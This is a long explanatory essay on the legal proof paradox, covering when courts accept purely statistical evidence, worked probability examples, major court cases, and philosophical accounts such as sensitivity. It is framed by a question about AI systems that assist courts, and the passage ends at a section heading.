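# Do AI systems that assist courts respect the rule against guilt by statistics alone?

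## What is purely statistical evidence, and what is the puzzle about it?

Purely statistical evidence, which lawyers also call naked statistical evidence, is a base rate that one side in a trial offers as proof about a particular person or event. A base rate is the share of a group that has some property, such as the share of a town's buses that are blue or the share of the prisoners in a yard who joined in an attack. Courts are often unwilling to find anyone guilty or liable on such evidence alone, even when it makes guilt as probable as an eyewitness's testimony would. Legal scholars have argued on and off since the mid-twentieth century about whether that reluctance makes sense, and philosophers have more recently joined them. The dispute now bears on whether AI systems that help decide cases show the same restraint.

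### Standards of proof

A court must decide a case even when the evidence leaves some doubt, so it needs a rule for when the evidence is strong enough, called the standard of proof. In most civil cases, where one party typically wants compensation from another, the standard is the balance of probabilities (Americans say "preponderance of the evidence"). According to Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, a common reading of this is "more likely than not". In a criminal case the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which is much harder. The same events can therefore lead to different results in different courts. For example, a criminal jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder in 1995, and a victim's family later won a civil suit against him.

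The usual justification for the difference appeals to the cost of mistakes. A demanding standard protects the innocent and lets more of the guilty go free, and the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer. Decision theory can turn a ratio of this kind into a number. Let P be the probability of guilt. Convicting carries a probability of 1 − P of punishing an innocent person, and acquitting carries a probability of P of releasing a guilty one. Convicting then has the lower expected cost only when

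P / (1 − P) > (cost of convicting an innocent person) / (cost of acquitting a guilty one).

If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the probability of guilt, P, has to exceed 0.9 for a conviction. Blackstone's ratio of ten to one raises that threshold to about 0.91. In a civil case, a wrong verdict for the plaintiff seems about as bad as a wrong verdict for the defendant, so the ratio is one and the threshold is 0.5.

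This way of thinking leads to the threshold view, which holds that a standard of proof is met whenever the probability of guilt or liability passes a fixed number. Philosophers call it legal probabilism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives 0.5 as the natural figure for civil cases and 0.95 as a typical proposal for criminal ones, but notes that most legal scholars do not hold the view. Judges do not agree on a criminal figure. In the 1960s, a researcher asked a sample of judges to put a number on "beyond a reasonable doubt". Almost a third answered 1, meaning certainty, and more than two thirds answered 0.95 or less. The threshold view is much harder to reject for the civil standard, because it is not obvious what "more likely than not" could mean except a probability above one half.

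### Three stock cases

The case against the threshold view rests largely on invented examples, and three of them recur throughout the literature.

One hundred prisoners are exercising in a prison yard when ninety-nine of them carry out a planned attack on a guard. No evidence shows which prisoner took no part, and the state puts one of them, Jones, on trial. The probability that Jones took part is 0.99. The example goes back to the legal scholar Charles Nesson. As Shaviro (1989) retells it in *Statistical-Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, Nesson's version had twenty-five prisoners, including one innocent man who hid in a shed, so the probability was 0.96. In *Reasonable Doubt and Permissive Inferences*, Nesson (1979) held that reasonable doubt rules out any "unassisted leap from aggregate likelihood to a conclusion of guilt" in a specific case.

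The gatecrasher case comes from Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). Of the 1,000 spectators at a rodeo, only 499 paid. There were no tickets, and no witness can tell who paid and who climbed the fence. The organizers sue one spectator for the price of admission. The probability that he did not pay is 0.501, which is just enough for them to win on the threshold view. Cohen thought it plainly unjust that someone should lose when there is an agreed probability of 0.499 that he paid. He also argued that if the organizers can win against one spectator, they can win against every other on the same evidence, and so collect admission from all 1,000, including the 499 who had already paid.

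The blue bus is the civil example that lawyers know best. In the original version, from Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), a blue bus negligently runs down the plaintiff, and the defendant operates four-fifths of the blue buses in town. Later writers usually say that the plaintiff saw only a bus, of no stated colour, and that the Blue Bus Company runs 75, 80 or 90 per cent of all the buses. Tribe modelled the example on a real Massachusetts lawsuit, which the plaintiff lost.

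In each example, the evidence applies equally to every member of a group. Nothing in it distinguishes Jones from the other ninety-nine prisoners. Such evidence is usually contrasted with individualized evidence, which concerns what this party did on this occasion. A guard's report of seeing Jones strike a blow would be individualized evidence.

A case can count as purely statistical even if most of its evidence is of the ordinary kind. Ross, in *Recent work on the proof paradox*, explains that a verdict rests on statistics alone when one of the claims a party has to prove is supported only by statistics. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, gives an example. Mrs. Smith sees a taxi weaving towards her, swerves, and crashes. She could not make out its colour, but six out of ten cabs in town that night belonged to Red Cab. Her testimony is good individualized evidence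 that a cab caused the crash, but this statistic is her only evidence of whose cab it was. The puzzle is whether such a statistic is enough to prove the claim, not whether a court may hear it.

### The same probability by two routes

A matched pair of cases shows that statistics can make guilt as probable as an eyewitness does, so the puzzle cannot be just that the numbers are too low. Suppose a bus forces a driver off the road at night, in a town where Blue Bus and Red Bus are the only operators. The driver sues Blue Bus, and the parties disagree only about whose bus it was. In one version, Blue Bus runs 80 per cent of the buses and nobody saw the colour. In the other, the two companies run equal fleets and a witness testifies that the bus was blue. Tests show that this witness, in that light, identifies a bus's colour correctly 80 per cent of the time, whichever colour it is.

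Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the probability that Blue Bus is responsible. Its simplest form uses odds, which compare the probabilities of two rival hypotheses:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio measures the force of the evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. In a criminal case, the first hypothesis is that the person is guilty and the second is that the person is innocent.

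Where Blue Bus runs most of the buses, the prior odds are 0.8 / 0.2, or 4 to 1 (assuming that the two companies' buses are equally likely to cause an accident on that road). There is no further evidence pointing to either company, so the likelihood ratio is 1:

1 × (0.8 / 0.2) = 4.

Where the fleets are equal, the prior odds are even. The witness would say "blue" with probability 0.8 if the bus was blue and with probability 0.2 if it was red:

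(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.5 / 0.5) = 4.

Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 4/5, so both versions give a probability of exactly 0.8. On the threshold view, the driver should win both. Yet the testimony seems enough for a verdict, while the company's share of the buses does not. In *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), Schauer reports that the overwhelming majority of American courts would refuse to hold the company liable on that basis. This is the proof paradox, in which two bodies of evidence can make liability equally probable while only one of them seems sufficient to prove it.

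The refusal leads to more wrong verdicts. In a hundred fleet-share cases, courts would be wrong eighty times on average if they always found for the company, and twenty times if they always found for the driver. As Shaviro points out, a verdict for the plaintiff appears to minimize the risk of an unjust decision.

In criminal law, treating a 1 per cent chance of innocence as a reasonable doubt does little to resolve the paradox. Courts sometimes convict on the word of a single eyewitness, and few people who know the research on memory under stress would call such a witness 99 per cent reliable. As Ross observes, this leaves unexplained why strong statistics cannot also support a conviction. Requiring a higher probability of guilt does not help much either, since one can always imagine a larger prison yard in which all but one of the prisoners are guilty.

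Schauer attributes part of the difficulty to verdicts being all or nothing. A statistician might let the rodeo recover about half the ticket price from each of the 1,000 spectators, which would bring in roughly what the gatecrashers owed. Civil courts hardly ever divide damages by probability in this way. The approach would not help in criminal cases like the prison yard, because nobody wants a defendant who is 70 per cent likely to be guilty to serve 70 per cent of a sentence.

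### Why "statistical" does not mean "resting on a generalization"

Both the fleet share and the witness's report depend on generalizations, so the difference between them cannot be only that the witness describes this particular bus. In *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, the legal theorist Chiao (2023) points out that trust in eyewitnesses depends on generalizations about how well people see, remember and report. If people were generally bad at recognizing one another, there would be no point in calling witnesses. In the matched pair, the stated reason to believe the witness is itself a generalization, that such reports are right 80 per cent of the time.

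Schauer illustrates this with a blind passenger who testifies that the vehicle was a bus because it sounded like one. Anyone weighing that testimony would ask how often such sounds had come from buses. Schauer argues that sight works the same way, though sighted people seldom notice. Individualized evidence is also not always better than statistical evidence. Schauer imagines a plaintiff who thinks she read "Rapid Transit" on the side of the bus, on a foggy night, without her glasses, from 300 feet away. Her reading may well be less than 80 per cent reliable, yet a court would almost certainly let a jury consider it.

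"Statistical" cannot just mean "numerical" either. In Thomson's example, a man claims that an employer rejected him because of his race, and presents figures showing that the racial make-up of the workforce differs widely from that of the local population. Thomson counts these figures as individualized evidence because they suggest an intention to discriminate, which would explain both the make-up of the workforce and the man's rejection. Conversely, "most buses on this road are blue" contains no number, but it is a base rate just as "80 per cent of buses on this road are blue" is.

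Schauer concludes that the distinction is one of degree. The argument does show that all evidence relies on generalization, but the two cases in the matched pair still differ. The generalization about witnesses is a reason to trust a report about the bus that caused the crash, whereas the fleet share is a generalization with no such report to support. Chiao, who is sceptical of the courts' reluctance, similarly calls statistical evidence "bare" when it gives the rate of some property in a population without discriminating between defendants who have it and defendants who do not. That is enough to sort the standard cases. There is still dispute over how to define individualized evidence exactly, and over whether it gives a court something like knowledge that a base rate cannot.

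### Two errors of reasoning, and a different kind of problem

Two well-known mistakes about probability often come up in discussions of the prison yard problem and are easy to confuse with it.

Base-rate neglect, or the base-rate fallacy, is the failure to take a relevant base rate into account. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, studied it with a problem much like the matched pair, except that the fleets are unequal. In a city where 85 per cent of the cabs are Blue and 15 per cent are Green, a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time says that the cab in a hit-and-run was Green. The odds that it was Green are

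(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.15 / 0.85) = 12/17,

which is a probability of 0.41. The cab was more probably Blue, despite the witness. Of 52 people who tried the problem, 36 per cent answered 80 per cent, as if the make-up of the fleets did not matter, and only about a tenth came anywhere near the right answer. Equal fleets keep this error out of the matched pair, since with even prior odds the witness's accuracy and the probability that the witness is right happen to coincide.

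The prosecutor's fallacy is to mistake the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence for the chance that a person who matches is innocent. Thompson and Schumann named it in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (1987), after talking to an experienced deputy district attorney. This prosecutor reasoned that if the defendant and the culprit share a blood type found in 10 per cent of people, there is a 90 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty. But the probability of guilt also depends on the other evidence. If that evidence put it at 0.2, the prior odds are 1 to 4, the match has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.1 = 10, and the posterior odds of 2.5 to 1 give a probability of 0.71. The wording of the statistic affects how many people make the mistake. In an experiment with 144 students, Thompson and Schumann described a hair match that would occur by chance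 in 2 per cent of people. Of the 72 students who read that there was "only a two percent chance" of a match if the defendant were innocent, 16 put the probability of guilt at exactly 98 per cent. Of the 72 who read instead that about 20,000 people in the city would match, three did.

The blood type figure in that example is the frequency of a trait that links a defendant to a crime, and the laboratory found that trait in this defendant. The figure is not a base rate of guilt, unlike the 99 in 100 in the prison yard example, which is the share of a group who are guilty. No one tested Jones for anything.

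Unlike both mistakes, resting a verdict on a base rate alone need not involve any error about probability. Better statistical training might not change a vote to convict Jones, and it might even make 0.99 more persuasive to someone who used to neglect base rates. Reluctance to rely on a base rate can have good or bad grounds. Bar-Hillel thought that some of the courts' objections to such evidence reflected sound reasoning and that others were plain cases of the base-rate fallacy.

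A language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of text to predict which words will follow a given passage. Its answers therefore come from statistical correlations in that text, as Chiao stresses. A model that helps a court weigh evidence could avoid both base-rate neglect and the prosecutor's fallacy, put the probability of Jones's guilt at exactly 0.99, and still recommend a conviction.

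## When do courts accept statistics as proof, and when do they refuse?

A model would depart from court practice if it recommended convicting Jones, but also if it never drew a conclusion about one party from statistics. Courts convict people on DNA matches and have let cancer patients sue drug companies based on the companies' market shares. No single rule covers all these decisions, but much depends on what the statistic was supposed to prove.

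### Whose bus, and which couple?

The blue bus example comes from *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945), a Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court case. At about one in the morning, an oncoming bus forced a woman to swerve into a parked car on Main Street in Winthrop. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". Rapid Transit held the only franchise for a bus line on that street, and its timetable listed a 12:45 bus, on a half-hour run, from the place she was driving towards. The trial judge directed a verdict for the company, and the Supreme Judicial Court agreed. Private and chartered buses could also use the street, so the court said that at most "perhaps the mathematical chances somewhat favor" her claim. But it held that a claim is proved on the balance of probabilities when the evidence produces "actual belief" in its truth.

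The court's reasoning went beyond doubt about how strong the odds were, although nobody had given it a percentage or counted the chartered buses. It relied on an earlier Massachusetts ruling that even if coloured cars outnumber black ones among the current year's models, a court cannot infer from this that an undescribed new car is coloured. The proportions in that example are not in doubt, and the ruling still treats them as insufficient.

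The best-known criminal refusal, the California Supreme Court's *People v. Collins* (1968), is less clear-cut. Someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. A neighbour saw a white woman with a blonde ponytail run to a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Malcolm and Janet Collins fitted this description. At their trial, the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain that one can multiply the probabilities of independent events, and then supplied probabilities of his own: 1 in 10 for a partly yellow car, 1 in 4 for a man with a moustache, 1 in 10 for a woman with a ponytail, 1 in 3 for a blonde, 1 in 10 for a Black man with a beard, and 1 in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car. Together they give

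1/10 × 1/4 × 1/10 × 1/3 × 1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/12,000,000.

The prosecutor invited the jury to treat this as the chance that the couple were innocent. There was also other evidence against them. The neighbour identified Malcolm Collins in court, though he had been unsure at a police line-up. Collins had run from the police, and the day after the robbery the couple had $35 to pay traffic fines, about the sum in the purse.

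The court reversed Malcolm's conviction (Janet had not appealed) for several reasons. The prosecutor had no evidence for any of the six probabilities. He had not shown that the traits were independent, and they plainly were not, since most men with beards also have moustaches. His calculation assumed that the witnesses had described the robbers correctly and that the driver's beard was real. Few jurors could resist giving such a number too much weight, and most defence lawyers did not know enough mathematics to challenge it.

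Even a correct figure would have measured only how rare such couples were, without showing which of them committed the robbery. An appendix to the opinion works this out. Suppose N couples might have been in the area, and the description fits each of them with probability 1/N. For large N, the chance that it fits more than one couple, given that it fits at least one, is close to

(e − 2) / (e − 1) ≈ 0.42,

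where e is about 2.718. So if there were 12 million possible couples, the prosecutor's own number implied a chance of over 40 per cent that a second couple matched the description. (This is not the chance that the Collinses were innocent, because they might have been the guilty couple even if another one matched.) The court compared the prosecutor's argument to convicting a man because a witness saw either him or his twin.

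Most of these are objections to bad statistics. The 1 in 12 million figure was meant to measure how common a description was, and the prosecutor plainly committed the prosecutor's fallacy in using it. The court said it saw "no inherent incompatibility" between law and mathematics, which left open the use of better statistics.

### DNA matches

DNA evidence relies on the same multiplication. An analyst compares a sample from the crime scene with the suspect's DNA at several points on the genome, and multiplies the frequencies of the variants there to estimate how rare the whole profile is. In *People v. Axell* (1991), the California Court of Appeal held that a laboratory's DNA statistics had the kind of foundation that the prosecutor's statistics in *Collins* had lacked.

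"Cold hits", in which the police have no suspect until they search a database of DNA profiles, raise a harder question. The California Supreme Court considered one in *People v. Nelson* (2008). Ollie George, a 19-year-old student, was raped and murdered in 1976. Some 25 years later, analysts compared semen from her sweater with about 184,000 profiles of convicted offenders and found one match, Dennis Nelson. At trial, the prosecution put the chance that a random unrelated person would match at no more than 1 in 930 sextillion (93 followed by 22 zeros). There was also evidence from 1976. A witness had reported Nelson's car as the one he had seen George in around the time she disappeared, and Nelson had given detectives a confused account of his movements. His lawyers did not deny that the semen was his, but argued that he and George had had consensual sex a few days earlier and that somebody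 else had killed her.

Nelson objected that searching a large database makes a coincidental match more likely. If a profile occurs in one person in a million and the police search 100,000 profiles, there is about a 1 in 10 chance of a match even when the real source is not in the database. The court agreed with the arithmetic but allowed the unadjusted figure because it still measured how rare the profile was. Adjusting for the 184,000 profiles searched made no practical difference in Nelson's case, since the chance of a coincidental match was still about 1 in 5 quintillion. According to the Daily Journal's *Guilt by the Numbers*, almost every American judge who had considered the objection had rejected it.

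The ruling concerned what a jury may hear, and did not decide whether a database hit is enough to convict by itself. Some convictions do depend heavily on one. In the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Koua Xiong* (2013), the defendant had been convicted of murdering a taxi driver, and the police had no suspect until a database search matched him to blood in and on the taxi. Kotsoglou (2022), in *The Specific Evidence Rule*, reports that the English Court of Appeal first treated DNA as insufficient on its own, and later held that no legal principle stops a jury from considering a case that depends solely on DNA found on an article left at the scene. The disputed articles included a scarf, a balaclava and the firing pin of a grenade. With objects like these, the doubt is often about how the DNA got there, which a smaller match probability does not resolve.

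A DNA match, like the blood type match but unlike the prison yard figure, comes from a test on the defendant. The test would almost certainly have excluded Nelson if the semen had been someone else's, so its likelihood ratio is enormous. Nelson's profile is also too rare to raise the problem of the second couple. In a world of seven billion people, the expected number of unrelated people who shared it by chance was less than one hundred-trillionth.

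### What 117 other smugglers did

Charles Shonubi's case is a clearer example than Collins of courts refusing statistics as proof, because the statistics were real and several experts had analysed them. Customs officers stopped Shonubi, a toll collector from New Jersey, at a New York airport in December 1991. He had swallowed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, his punishment depended on all the heroin he had smuggled, including any that the jury had not considered. Work and passport records showed that he had made eight trips to Nigeria in 15 months, which he could not have afforded on his salary of $12,000. Judge Jack Weinstein multiplied 427.4 grams by eight and sentenced him to 151 months.

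In *United States v. Shonubi* (1993), the Second Circuit accepted that Shonubi had smuggled heroin on other trips, but it refused to estimate the total by multiplying the amount found on one trip by the number of trips. The court wrote that "such surmise" could not replace "specific proof of quantity", for example drug records, admissions or live testimony.

Weinstein then gathered statistics on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport with heroin in their stomachs during the period of the eight trips. A government expert had a computer pick seven of them at random, add up their loads and repeat this 100,000 times. This Monte Carlo simulation gave a 75 per cent probability that Shonubi had carried more than 2,712.6 grams on his seven earlier trips. Weinstein more cautiously put the total for all eight trips at between 1,000 and 3,000 grams, and imposed the same sentence. The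 Second Circuit set the sentence aside again in *United States v. Shonubi* (1997). The judges conceded that the data "arguably provided some basis for an estimate", but they had asked for evidence of Shonubi's own conduct, and the data covered only other smugglers. The final sentence was 97 months (*United States v. Shonubi*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York).

The government had to prove the quantity only on the balance of probabilities, so the criminal standard does not explain the result. The appeal judges based their rule on the unusual severity of guidelines that punish uncharged conduct as if a jury had convicted the defendant of it. That makes the decision a narrower precedent than its language suggests. The decision is also hard to defend. The figure of 427.4 grams was an estimate, because a chemist had weighed the contents of only four of the 103 balloons.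 The judges answered that Shonubi had not challenged that estimate, and that it concerned his own balloons on the trip for which a jury had convicted him. But the multiplication they rejected in 1993 also started from his own balloons. A sentence based on 427.4 grams also treated the other seven trips as if they had involved no heroin, although the same court had accepted that they probably did. Weinstein complied, but according to Kotsoglou he objected that the requirement of specific evidence had no legal basis.

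Courts outside the common-law world have shown similar reluctance. In Germany, where the law rests mainly on codes, the Federal Labour Court considered a Monte Carlo simulation and held, according to Kotsoglou, that such statistical data were not conclusive for the individual case.

### When nobody can tell who caused the harm

The clearest case of a court accepting market share as a substitute for proof is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1980. Doctors had prescribed a synthetic hormone, DES, to prevent miscarriages, and decades later it caused cancer in some of the daughters of women who had taken it. Ross explains in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps* that the daughters could not find out which of the many manufacturers had made their mothers' pills. The court held that a daughter could sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each company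 would then pay a portion of her damages equal to its own market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. Market share replaced only the proof of who had made the pills. The daughter still had to prove in the ordinary way that DES had injured her and that the companies were at fault.

Market-share liability divides damages by probability, which civil courts hardly ever allow. Under *Sindell*, a company with 10 per cent of the market pays a tenth of the damages in every case, including the nine in ten where another firm made the pills. Over many cases, each company pays for roughly the harm it caused. On the threshold view, by contrast, that company would pay nothing, and a company with 65 per cent of the market would pay all the damages.

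British courts instead relaxed the test for causation when they faced a similar gap in proof. Mesothelioma is a cancer that asbestos causes, usually decades after exposure, and doctors cannot tell which exposure was responsible. A worker with several negligent employers could therefore never prove which of them had caused the disease. In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords held that it was enough to show that an employer had materially increased the risk. *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Ltd* (2011) tested whether this rule applied when there was only one employer. Enid Costello had breathed small amounts of asbestos at Greif's factory for 18 years, in addition to the traces that everyone breathes. The trial judge found that the factory had raised her risk of mesothelioma from 24 to 28.39 cases per million, or by 18 per cent.

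The judge dismissed her estate's claim because the factory had not doubled her risk. If two sources of risk act separately, the probability that the second one caused the disease is

(risk with the exposure − risk without it) / (risk with the exposure),

which exceeds one half only when the exposure more than doubles the risk. In Mrs Costello's case it was 4.39 / 28.39, or about 0.15. Her estate nevertheless won. As the UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* reports, all seven judges of the UK Supreme Court agreed that the *Fairchild* rule also covers a single employer. The Law Gazette's *Negligence* summarizes the reasoning: too little was known about mesothelioma for a court to decide its cause from epidemiological data, meaning statistics on how disease varies with exposure.

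Ross counts the asbestos cases as examples of courts relying on bare statistics, though he acknowledges that lawyers disagree about how to interpret those cases. *Sienkiewicz* does not fit his reading well, because the judges used statistics to establish that Greif had increased the risk but declined to use the same statistics to decide what had caused the disease. The estate would have lost if they had.

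The law was less settled for other diseases. The Court of Appeal had earlier ruled for a dye worker who smoked and had bladder cancer, because chemicals at work had more than doubled the risk from smoking. In *Sienkiewicz*, Lord Mance left open whether epidemiology could ever prove a case by itself, and hoped that this would happen only "in the rarest of cases". The article *Expert Evidence, "Naked Statistics" and Standards of Proof* disagrees with him, arguing that there is no objection in principle because a judge can find causation more likely than not without believing outright that it occurred. The Massachusetts judges in the bus case had required something closer to outright belief.

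### Discrimination and unpaid work

In some cases the fact in dispute is itself a pattern. American civil rights law allows a "pattern or practice" claim that an employer discriminates routinely. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the government showed that Black workers were 5 per cent of a trucking company's staff but only 8 of its 1,828 long-distance drivers. It also called witnesses to more than 40 specific instances of discrimination. The Supreme Court found that the statistics and testimony together proved routine discrimination. When individual applicants sought compensation, that finding created a presumption that the company had discriminated against each of them, which the company could rebut by showing that it had turned that person down for a lawful reason.

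In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to presume discrimination from statistics. A Georgia jury had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer during a robbery. He relied on a study of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases, which found that defendants charged with killing white people were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those charged with killing Black people, after allowing for 39 non-racial factors. The Court rejected his claim because he had to prove that the decision-makers in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose, and he offered no evidence specific to that case.

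Weak numbers alone do not explain this refusal. Among cases of middling severity, where the study's main author placed McCleskey's, the death penalty followed in 34.4 per cent of those with white victims and 14.4 per cent of those with Black victims. The first rate is more than double the second, so by the trial judge's reasoning in *Sienkiewicz*, the victim's race would more likely than not account for a given death sentence in the white-victim group (58 per cent, if the cases were otherwise alike). The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that it had accepted statistics as proof of intent in employment cases and in challenges to the selection of jury pools. It distinguished capital sentencing partly because criminal justice depends on discretion, and it required "exceptionally clear proof" that anyone had abused that discretion. The vote was 5 to 4, and according to the Death Penalty Information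 Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp*, Justice Lewis Powell, who wrote the majority opinion, later named it as the decision in which he most wished he had voted differently.

By contrast, the Supreme Court accepted statistical evidence in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016). Workers at a pork plant in Iowa claimed overtime for the minutes they spent putting on and taking off protective gear, which Tyson had not recorded. An expert studied 744 videotaped observations and calculated averages of 18 minutes a day for some departments and 21.25 for another. The workers also testified, and Tyson's records showed their other hours. The Court upheld a jury's award of about $2.9 million because each worker could have relied on the same averages when suing alone. When an employer fails to keep the records the law requires, its workers may use a reasonable estimate to prove the missing time.

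### What separates the two groups

The probability of being right does not explain when courts accept statistics as proof. Mrs Costello's estate won although the chance that Greif had caused her illness was about 0.15, and a court overturned Shonubi's longer sentence although the government's estimate was probably nearer the truth than zero. The division between civil and criminal cases does not explain the decisions either, since the court in *Smith*, a civil case, refused statistical proof, while criminal courts have accepted it in DNA convictions.

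What the statistic describes better explains whether courts accept it. DNA figures help a court interpret a test on the defendant. Employment figures describe the defendant employer's overall conduct, which the plaintiffs have to prove. But the franchise in *Smith* and the 117 smugglers in *Shonubi* only let the courts guess at a single event from information about a group.

The exceptions mostly involve a defendant who has already done something wrong and a claimant who cannot fairly be blamed for the missing evidence. The DES makers and asbestos employers had been careless towards the people who later fell ill, or towards others in the same position, and Tyson had failed to keep records. Ross describes the drug and asbestos cases as "epistemic gaps", in which someone has wrongfully caused harm and the court can identify the group of possible culprits, but the victim cannot show which of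 them was responsible. He notes that the blue bus case closely resembles them. One difference is that every DES maker a plaintiff sued was allegedly negligent, whereas only one bus company's driver forced the car off the road.

These distinctions do not resolve every conflict. The court in *Tyson* accepted an average over co-workers as proof of how long one worker spent changing, but the court in *Shonubi* rejected an average over fellow smugglers as proof of how much one smuggler carried. Tyson's workers wore similar gear in the same plant, and the company was to blame for the lack of records, but honest records are also missing in smuggling cases because smugglers do not keep them. *Teamsters* and *McCleskey* are just as hard to reconcile for anyone who doubts that discretion should make discrimination harder to prove. A model that learned from *Tyson* and *Teamsters* would give different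 advice from one that learned from *Shonubi* and *McCleskey*.

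## Does statistical evidence fall short of knowledge?

Court decisions do not yield a single rule about statistical proof, so many philosophers have looked for one in epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief. They often start with a woman who holds one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets. After the draw, she correctly believes that her ticket lost, but her only reason is the long odds against it. Most philosophers deny that she knows it. Now suppose instead that her ticket won, and that she reads this in a local newspaper that is right about 70 per cent of the time. Fratantonio, in *Evidence, Risk, and Proof Paradoxes*, finds it plausible that her belief is justified, and perhaps even that she knows. A court whose only evidence is a company's share of the buses resembles the woman relying on the odds, while a witness's testimony resembles the newspaper report.

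The comparison is imperfect because a lottery example is about what someone should believe, whereas a trial is about what a court should do. Philosophers also disagree about whether the woman's belief that her ticket lost is at least justified. An account of this kind has to explain both why the fleet share is not enough and why the witness's testimony is. Fratantonio argues that several recent accounts have difficulty explaining both.

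Three cases show how the accounts differ. The first two are the matched pair. In one, Blue Bus runs 80 per cent of the buses, and in the other, a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time says the bus was blue. The third is a cold hit, adapted from an example Ross uses. The victim of an assault in a secluded park cannot describe the attacker, and the police have a suspect only because the attacker's DNA matches a profile in a database. The profile is so rare that almost certainly nobody else has it.

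### A causal connection

Many later accounts build on Thomson's 1986 article, the source of Mrs. Smith and the taxi. Thomson held that individualized evidence has an appropriate causal connection with the fact it is meant to prove. If the bus was blue, its colour helped cause the witness to say "blue". The connection can also run from the evidence to the fact, as when a motive leads to a crime, or both can have the same cause, as in Thomson's discrimination example. Because of this connection, a court that reaches the right verdict has not just been lucky. The fleet share has no such connection, but the DNA match does, since the attacker's presence in the park put the DNA there.

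Much depends on what "appropriate" means. A company that runs more buses causes more accidents, so its market share is causally relevant to accidents in general, but it doesn't connect the company with this particular accident.

Courts also cannot observe the connection. If the witness misremembered, the bus's colour did not cause her to say "blue", and the court may have no way to tell. Fratantonio objects that a standard of proof has to guide courts, and they cannot follow a rule that depends on facts they cannot access. A defender of Thomson can reply that a court needs only good reason to think the connection exists. But in the matched pair, that reason is the witness's 80 per cent accuracy, and the fleet share makes the company's liability just as probable.

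A causal connection also does not guarantee that testimony is useful. A witness might see a blue bus hit the car, but hate the bus company so much that she would have blamed it whatever she saw. The bus's colour may have helped cause her testimony, but a court that knew about her grudge would learn nothing from what she said.

### What the court would have believed otherwise

Sensitivity deals with the case of the hostile witness. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. Philosophers spell this out with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. A belief is sensitive if the person does not hold it in the nearest worlds where it is false, meaning those that differ least from how things actually are. Robert Nozick proposed sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge in 1981, and David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher applied it to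 statistical evidence in 2012.

A verdict based on Blue Bus's 80 per cent share of the buses is insensitive, because the share would have been the same if a red bus had caused the crash, and the court would still have blamed Blue Bus. The honest witness would probably have said "red" if the bus had been red, so a verdict based on her testimony tends to be sensitive. If somebody else had committed the assault, the sample would have contained that person's DNA, and the laboratory would have found no match with the defendant.

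Michael Blome-Tillmann (2015) found a case in which purely statistical evidence passes the sensitivity test. Sarah walks to the pub every Saturday to watch the football, because she cannot afford to go to the stadium. One day she sees people climbing in without paying and joins them. The only evidence against her is that security cameras photographed her inside and that 80 per cent of the crowd were gatecrashers. If Sarah had not gatecrashed, she would have been in the pub and nobody would have sued her. The verdict against her is therefore sensitive, although it seems no better than a verdict against any other spectator.

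Melchior (2024), in *The sensitivity of legal proof*, replies that the proof against Sarah has two steps, and that each must be sensitive. The photographs show that she was in the stadium, and they would not have shown this if she had been elsewhere. The attendance figures are supposed to show that she did not pay, but they would have been the same if she had been there with a ticket, so this step fails. Melchior also states the requirement in terms of relevant alternatives, the rival possibilities that a court has to take seriously. The requirement is met only if the evidence would not have pointed to guilt had one of those alternatives been true.

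This repair makes DNA evidence harder to classify. If the attacker were a stranger who happened to share the defendant's profile, as the defence might suggest, the laboratory would still have reported a match. The evidence is therefore not sensitive to that possibility, just as the attendance figures are not sensitive to the possibility that Sarah bought a ticket. The cold hit passes only if a coincidental match is too remote to take seriously. It is remote because the profile is rare, and the profile's rarity is itself a statistic.

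Requiring sensitivity also seems to rule out reasonable mistakes. As Ross points out, a false verdict is never sensitive, because the court reached it even though it was false. Yet a court would surely be entitled to believe several convincing witnesses who all made the same mistake. Melchior answers that courts need sensitive methods rather than sensitive beliefs, and that one can call a method sensitive before using it. But he also accepts that a sensitive method does not give a false indication of guilt, so relying on the mistaken witnesses would still fail his test.

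Real cases also challenge the sensitivity account. Pardo (2026), in *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof*, returns to *Tyson Foods*, in which workers proved their unpaid time with an average. The average would have been almost the same if one worker had dressed unusually quickly, but the U.S. Supreme Court accepted it. Enoch and Spectre had replied that the workers' figures concerned the circumstances of the case, whereas their own account was about base rates of guilt or liability. Pardo objects that the average was proof of the central disputed fact about each worker. His objection counts against sensitivity as a description of the law, but it leaves open whether *Tyson* was an exception justified by the missing records.

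Enoch and Fisher, two of the sensitivity account's main defenders, do not think sensitivity matters in its own right. In *Sense and "Sensitivity"*, they use it to explain why people distrust statistical evidence, but argue that only the incentives verdicts create can justify that distrust.

### How easily the court could be wrong

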